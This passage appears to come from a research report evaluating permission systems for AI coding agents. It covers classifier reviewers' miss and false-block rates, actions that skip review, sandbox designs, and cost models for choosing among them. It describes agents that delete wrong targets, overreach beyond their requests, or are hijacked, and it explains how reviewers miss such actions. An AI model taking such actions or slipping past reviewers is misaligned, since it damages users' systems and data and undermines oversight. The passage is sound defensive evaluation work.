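Someone deciding whether to use auto mode needs the bottom row, because a harmful action does just as much damage when the classifier never reviewed it. The top row is more useful for improving the classifier. The edits raise the miss rate and lower the false-block rate, so quoting a single rate from either row would mislead.

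The benchmark probably exaggerates how often this happens, because in most real systems, deleting a line from a project file doesn't delete anything from cloud storage. But some teams do manage live systems through such files, and the gap affects them.

#### Why the classifier still missed most of what it reviewed

Skipped edits account for 11 of the 64 percentage points between Anthropic's 17% and AmPermBench's 81%. Much of the rest is probably because the right and wrong targets are so similar. The classifier doesn't receive the output of earlier tool calls, so it may lack the information to tell who owns a job. Without that information, a command to cancel `job-dev-4812-s` looks like exactly what the user requested. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned at launch that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous or it lacked context.

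Vague wording seems to matter less. The miss rate was 80.8% for the most explicit requests and 87.8% for the vaguest, but lowest (72.7%) for a level in between. Ji and colleagues also report that auto mode missed wrong actions more often when the request named one target (94.4%) than when it covered a broad group (77.6%). They say the confidence intervals don't overlap, but the intervals they give do. The mix of tasks also differed between the levels.

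The tests also apply different standards for what a reviewer should block. AmPermBench counts any change to a wrong target as harmful, even the loss of a single branch, whereas Anthropic's experiment with human testers used clearly dangerous commands, of which the classifier missed only 11%. Anthropic also tells its classifier to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized, such as a guess about which job a user meant by "cancel my job". Blocking that guess follows Anthropic's rule, but AmPermBench scores the block as false if the guess was correct.

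Auto mode allowed 17 of the 32 wrong job cancellations, although Anthropic says it should block guesses about which job to cancel.

#### How far to trust the 81%

A person checked 50 of the 253 labels and agreed with 44. Ji and colleagues show that reversing the six disputed labels would barely change the miss rate, but the check covered only a fifth of the actions. At the same rate of disagreement, the person would dispute about 30 of the 253 labels. Even if all 30 were acceptable actions wrongly counted as misses, the miss rate would still be 76%.

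The choice of tasks is a bigger concern because it affects the miss rate. Of the 142 harmful actions, 84 deleted stored files. The classifier missed 93% of those and 64% of the rest. Both figures come from tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the April 2026 classifier on tasks built to be difficult.

A high miss rate per action also doesn't show how much a reviewer improves the final result. The same model safely completed 38 of the 128 tasks with permission checks off and 42 with auto mode on. Safe completions rose from 14 to 19 of 32 for restarting services, fell from 7 to 6 for deleting stored files, and did not change for the other two kinds of task. The researchers ran each task once per setting, so the four-task difference could be due to chance.

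### Harm that the command doesn't show

A reviewer model, like a person reading an approval prompt, may see a command such as `make clean` without seeing the project's instructions for what that command deletes.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shall We Approve?* with 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites an important file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Blocking the safe version is always a false block, so the pairs show whether a reviewer can recognize danger or simply blocks many actions.

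Auto mode blocked the command in 3.9% of the harmless twins, but 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. These aren't quite the error rates of Anthropic's product, because the researchers ran its classifier on GPT-5.6 Luna, with a GLM model as the agent. Another reviewer in the test, Qwen3Guard, blocked nothing, so its false-block rate was zero.

Luna became stricter when the researchers gave it the whole conversation and their own instructions. Harm fell to 17.6%, but Luna blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. The researchers then built Caper, a system that runs each command in a copy of the workspace and shows the reviewer which files changed. With Caper, harm fell to 7.8% and false blocks to 1.0%. The cost per task on another benchmark rose only from 1.7 to 1.9 cents.

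Caper can't undo anything that leaves the copy, such as an email, so the researchers turned off the network. A malicious tool might also detect the trial run and delay its harmful actions. But for harm to local files, the experiment suggests that better evidence helps a reviewer more than stricter instructions.

These pairs would be a poor test of Codex's reviewer, because most of the harm happens inside the sandbox, where it doesn't check commands.

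### How a low false-block rate interrupts long sessions

An agent that works for hours may take hundreds of reviewed actions, so even a false-block rate of 0.4% can make at least one false block likely. If each action has an independent 0.4% chance of a false block, the chance of at least one in *n* actions is 1 − 0.996ⁿ.

Not every block interrupts the user. In OpenAI's snapshot, three of the seven denials did. Applying that share to a reviewer with a 0.4% false-block rate gives:

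| Reviewed actions | Average false blocks | Chance of at least one | Chance the agent stops for the user |
| --: | --: | --: | --: |
| 100 | 0.4 | 33% | 16% |
| 500 | 2 | 87% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 98% | 82% |

A user who leaves a 1,000-action job running overnight would therefore usually find in the morning that it had stopped to wait for approval, possibly within the first hour. Asking about every action would be far worse, but the user might have expected a 0.4% error rate to mean almost no interruptions.

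In practice, false blocks are not independent, because an agent that needs a particular command may try it several times, as agents did in AmPermBench when auto mode blocked acceptable restarts. When false blocks cluster this way, fewer sessions have one than if they were independent, but those that do are more likely to reach the limit of three in a row. When Anthropic described the system in March, an unattended run ended when it reached that limit, so the reviewer's mistakes could leave the task unfinished.

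False blocks can also outnumber correct ones. Suppose ten of 10,000 reviewed actions are dangerous, the miss rate is 17% and the false-block rate is 0.4%. The reviewer stops about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, so five of every six blocks are mistakes. Users who notice this may start overriding blocks without reading them, just as they approved prompts without reading them.

Anthropic says Claude Code now denies an action if the company's server fails to return a verdict, for example because the check timed out. These blocks involve no judgment about the action. A test on recorded actions would not include them, but they still delay the user. Evaluators should count them separately, since fixing them requires a more reliable connection, not a better classifier.

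## Combining the measurements for one deployment

When Anthropic published its classifier's 17% miss rate, it noted that this was a substantial improvement for someone who had turned permission checks off, but arguably a step back for someone who reviewed every action carefully. A company choosing between designs has to compare them on its own work and in the same units. One way is to estimate the net value of each design in money:

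Net value = value of completed tasks − running cost − cost of human time − expected harm

### Where each term comes from

The value of completed tasks is the number completed multiplied by the value of each one. The company can measure the number by running the same tasks under each design. It has to set the value per task itself, for example as the time a programmer saves minus the time spent checking the result.

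Running cost covers all model calls, including calls in failed runs and calls by an automated reviewer. The vendor may pay some of this cost. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the classifier's tokens.

Human time is the number of approvals, including those in failed runs, multiplied by the time each takes, plus the time spent configuring the system. Reducing the number of prompts doesn't reduce this time proportionally. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people took about 8 seconds per prompt when they had to answer 18, and 12 seconds when automated review reduced that to ten. They answered 44% fewer prompts but saved only 16% of the time, perhaps because automated review had removed the easy ones.

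Expected harm is the number of harmful actions the agent attempts, multiplied by the share that get through and the average loss from each. Planted requests and labeled actions are used to measure the share that get through. To estimate the number of attempts, someone has to read a random sample of sessions. The average loss has to come from the company's own repair bills, because severity grades aren't amounts of money, and a 10 on Anthropic's scale is far more than 43% worse than a 7.

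### One thousand tasks under three designs

Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 coding tasks on cloud machines where it has root access. The company is considering three designs: open access with a prompt before each edit or command, a sandbox with no exceptions, and a sandbox that the agent can leave if an automated reviewer agrees.

| | Open access with prompts | Sandbox | Sandbox with reviewer |
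| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| Tasks completed | 725 | 651 | 715 (assumed) |
| Value of each completed task | $50 (assumed) | $50 (assumed) | $50 (assumed) |
| Model cost | $1,000 (assumed) | $1,230 | $1,100 (assumed) |
| Times a person must step in | 4,500 | 0 | 3 |
| Hours answering | 10 | 0 | 0.5 (assumed) |
| Hours configuring | 0 (assumed) | 5 (assumed) | 5 (assumed) |
| Cost of an hour | $100 (assumed) | $100 (assumed) | $100 (assumed) |
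| Harmful actions attempted | 5 (assumed) | 5 (assumed) | 5 (assumed) |
| Harmful actions that run | 4.32 | 1 (assumed) | 1.39 |
| Average loss from each | $1,000 (assumed) | $1,000 (assumed) | $1,000 (assumed) |

The other values come from measurements, though not all from the same product:

- The 725 and 651 are the success rates that Davidovich and colleagues found on solvable tasks, and the sandbox's model cost includes the 23% average increase on those tasks.
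- If each task takes ten actions (assumed), Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot implies 720 requests to leave the sandbox, three of which end with the agent stopping for the user. Anthropic found that its sandbox removed 84% of prompts. If the 720 are the other 16%, open access would produce 4,500 prompts, which take ten hours at 8 seconds each.
- People block 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did.
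- Four of the five harmful actions need access outside the sandbox (assumed), and the reviewer misses 9.7% of those, as OpenAI's did on synthetic cases. The fifth does its damage inside the project, where neither sandbox stops it. Practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described agents that did more than they had asked without leaving the permitted workspace.

The results are:

| | Open access with prompts | Sandbox | Sandbox with reviewer |
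| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| Value of completed tasks | $36,250 | $32,550 | $35,750 |
| Running cost | −$1,000 | −$1,230 | −$1,100 |
| Human time | −$1,000 | −$500 | −$550 |
| Value before harm | $34,250 | $30,820 | $34,100 |
| Expected harm | −$4,320 | −$1,000 | −$1,390 |
| Net value | $29,930 | $29,820 | $32,710 |

Before counting harm, the sandbox without exceptions is worth $3,430 less per 1,000 tasks than open access. It stops 3.32 more harmful actions than the prompts do, so it pays for itself only if the average harmful action costs at least $1,030.

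This threshold depends heavily on the inputs. On a laptop where the agent never had root access, the agent would lose about 18 tasks to the sandbox instead of 74, and the threshold would fall to about $190. The estimate of 8 seconds per prompt also comes from people who had nothing else to do. A programmer who has to interrupt other work loses more time, and at 35 seconds per prompt the sandbox would be worth using even if it prevented no harm.

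The third design leads mainly because of the assumption that letting the agent request exceptions recovers 64 of the 74 lost tasks. Boundary-Bench didn't test this assumption, but the design would still beat the other sandbox if it recovered only seven.

Careful human review could be worth its cost where mistakes are expensive. Suppose someone spends a minute on each of the 4,500 prompts and stops 95% of harmful actions, including those inside the project. The review would take 75 hours and cost $7,500, so it would beat the sandbox with a reviewer only if the average harmful action cost more than about $5,600.

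### When a rare loss changes the ranking

The example so far has only ordinary accidents. Now add a small chance that, at some point in the 1,000 tasks, the agent tries to do something far worse, such as deleting the customer database and its backups. Assume that this requires leaving the sandbox, so the design without exceptions always prevents it, and that people and the reviewer miss it as often as other harmful actions. The net values become:

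| Chance of an attempt | Loss if it succeeds | Open access with prompts | Sandbox | Sandbox with reviewer |
| --: | --: | --: | --: | --: |
| 0.1% | $1 million | $29,070 | $29,820 | $32,620 |
| 1% | $1 million | $21,290 | $29,820 | $31,740 |
| 1% | $5 million | −$13,270 | $29,820 | $27,860 |
| 10% | $1 million | −$56,470 | $29,820 | $23,010 |

The sandbox without exceptions becomes a better choice than the one with a reviewer when the chance of a loss multiplied by its size exceeds about $29,800, as with a 1% chance of losing $3 million.

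That threshold depends heavily on the reviewer's miss rate. It falls to $15,300 with the 17% that Anthropic measured on real actions, and to about $670, or a 1% chance of losing $67,000, with the 70% that Ji and colleagues found for the actions auto mode's classifier reviewed. The 70% is probably too high here, because a reviewer may recognize the deletion of a whole database more easily than the similar-looking targets in Ji and colleagues' test. A company would need to test its reviewer on the particular disasters it fears.

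The chance of an attempt is even harder to measure. If a company has run 20,000 tasks without seeing one, the true chance could be as high as about 14% per 1,000 tasks (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, a possible loss of about $210,000 would be enough to favor the sandbox without exceptions. A company with a clean record may therefore be unable to tell which design has the higher net value.

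### Why an average misleads for irreversible harm

Expected harm counts a 1% chance of losing $2 million the same as a certain loss of $20,000. That is reasonable for a company that can absorb a $2 million loss, because its gains from other tasks eventually make up for it, but not for a company that the loss would bankrupt before it could make those gains.

Suppose such a company runs 100,000 tasks, with a 1% chance per 1,000 tasks that the agent attempts the $2 million mistake. The sandbox with a reviewer is worth about $95,000 more on average than the sandbox without exceptions, but it also carries a 9% chance of at least one such loss, which would close the company. The average doesn't show that risk or who would be harmed. If the agent leaks medical records, for example, most of the harm falls on patients who had no say in the design.

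The company can instead handle such cases with a hard limit. It first decides which outcomes it won't accept regardless of the benefits, removes the agent's ability to cause them, and then compares the net value of the remaining designs. It doesn't have to estimate how likely the agent is to try to cause those outcomes.

Claude Code's web version has a limit of this kind. According to Anthropic, it keeps the user's Git credentials outside the sandbox, so a hijacked agent can't leak them. A separate program checks each request, for example that the agent is pushing to the permitted branch, and only then attaches the real credential. For the database, the equivalent would be backups that the agent's account can't delete, so that lost data could be restored.

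A narrow limit can cost much less than a strict sandbox. If five of the 1,000 tasks need access to the live database, removing that access costs $250 in completed tasks. Adding this limit to the sandbox with a reviewer is worth its cost once the chance multiplied by the loss exceeds about $2,600, compared with $29,800 for banning all exceptions.

Anthropic's classifier should block actions called "hard denies" even at the user's request, but these are not hard limits in this sense, because a model has to recognize each action and can miss one. Limits that the operating system enforces don't depend on this recognition, but they can have gaps. Anthropic notes that many of its most surprising security failures occurred in containment.

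### Comparing designs with simulated users

Testing several designs on real people is slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to simulate the users. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built an agent that can run with different permission systems, and a program that tests those systems automatically. They compared six permission assistants that involve the user in different ways, across three scenarios and three kinds of simulated user.

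No assistant was best in every case. User input could significantly strengthen privacy and security, and help from a model could reduce the mental effort users spend on decisions. Brigham and colleagues also conclude that designers must account for users who tire of prompts.

In their example of an ambiguous request, someone emails the agent asking for the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a relative or a stranger, and perhaps only the user knows which. An assistant that asks the user has an advantage here over one that decides alone, but loses it if the user is too tired to read the question.

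Simulated users are good for testing how a design behaves under stated assumptions. Researchers can compare a simulated user who always answers correctly with one who approves everything to see how much protection depends on the person. They can also make a simulated user approve more often after 50 prompts to see which design this weakens most. Unlike a real person, the same simulated user can try every design without learning from the previous ones.

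Simulations can't establish how quickly real people tire, because the researchers choose that rate. They may also miss ways in which a design changes people's decisions. Yan's experiment can be used to check this, because real people faced the same seven acts of overreach under three designs. Suppose a simulated user approved each act as often as the people who were asked about every action. If those approval rates are applied to the prompts that reached the group with its own rules, the predicted share of overreach blocked is 61%, slightly more than the 59.6% for asking every time. The real people with rules blocked 39.6%, so the simulation would have ranked the two designs in the wrong order.

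Some of that gap may come from differences between the groups, since Yan recruited part of the rules group later. But a simulation with fixed approval rates can't detect how the design affects the person.

Giving a language model data about real people makes the simulation more realistic. *PrivacySIM* (2026) evaluates how well models simulate particular users, partly on the permission choices of 203 people in an earlier survey by Wu and colleagues. These people differed widely from each other, and the same person would share their location with one app but not another, so one "typical user" would represent few of them.

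Records of past approvals are a riskier source because, as Salerno and colleagues warn, repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep working. A model trained to imitate those approvals would reproduce those influences, and an evaluator might mistake the result for what people want. Simulated users are therefore most useful for narrowing six designs to two, which a company can then test on real people with planted requests.

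### What a published comparison should state

Anyone who wants to repeat a calculation like the one above with their own values needs at least the following:

- The model and harness, with versions and settings. If the provider's safety filters can redirect or end a run, the report should say how often they did. In Boundary-Bench they affected 98 runs and cost any one pair at most 2.2 points of success.
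- The policy, in enough detail to rebuild it, including whether the researchers fitted it to the tasks. Davidovich and colleagues published their full list of approved domains. The reference solutions used 21 domains that were not on it, and the researchers deliberately left those out.
- The task set, with the time limit, the number of attempts per task and the results without restrictions.
- How many tasks were still solvable under the policy and how the researchers checked, with results for all tasks and for the solvable ones.
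- The number of human approvals, including those in failed runs, and how long they took.
- The miss rate and the false-block rate of whoever or whatever approves actions, with the number of cases behind each, how the researchers labeled them, and which actions skipped review.
- Who answered the prompts, such as programmers working on their own projects, paid testers in a practice environment or simulated users.
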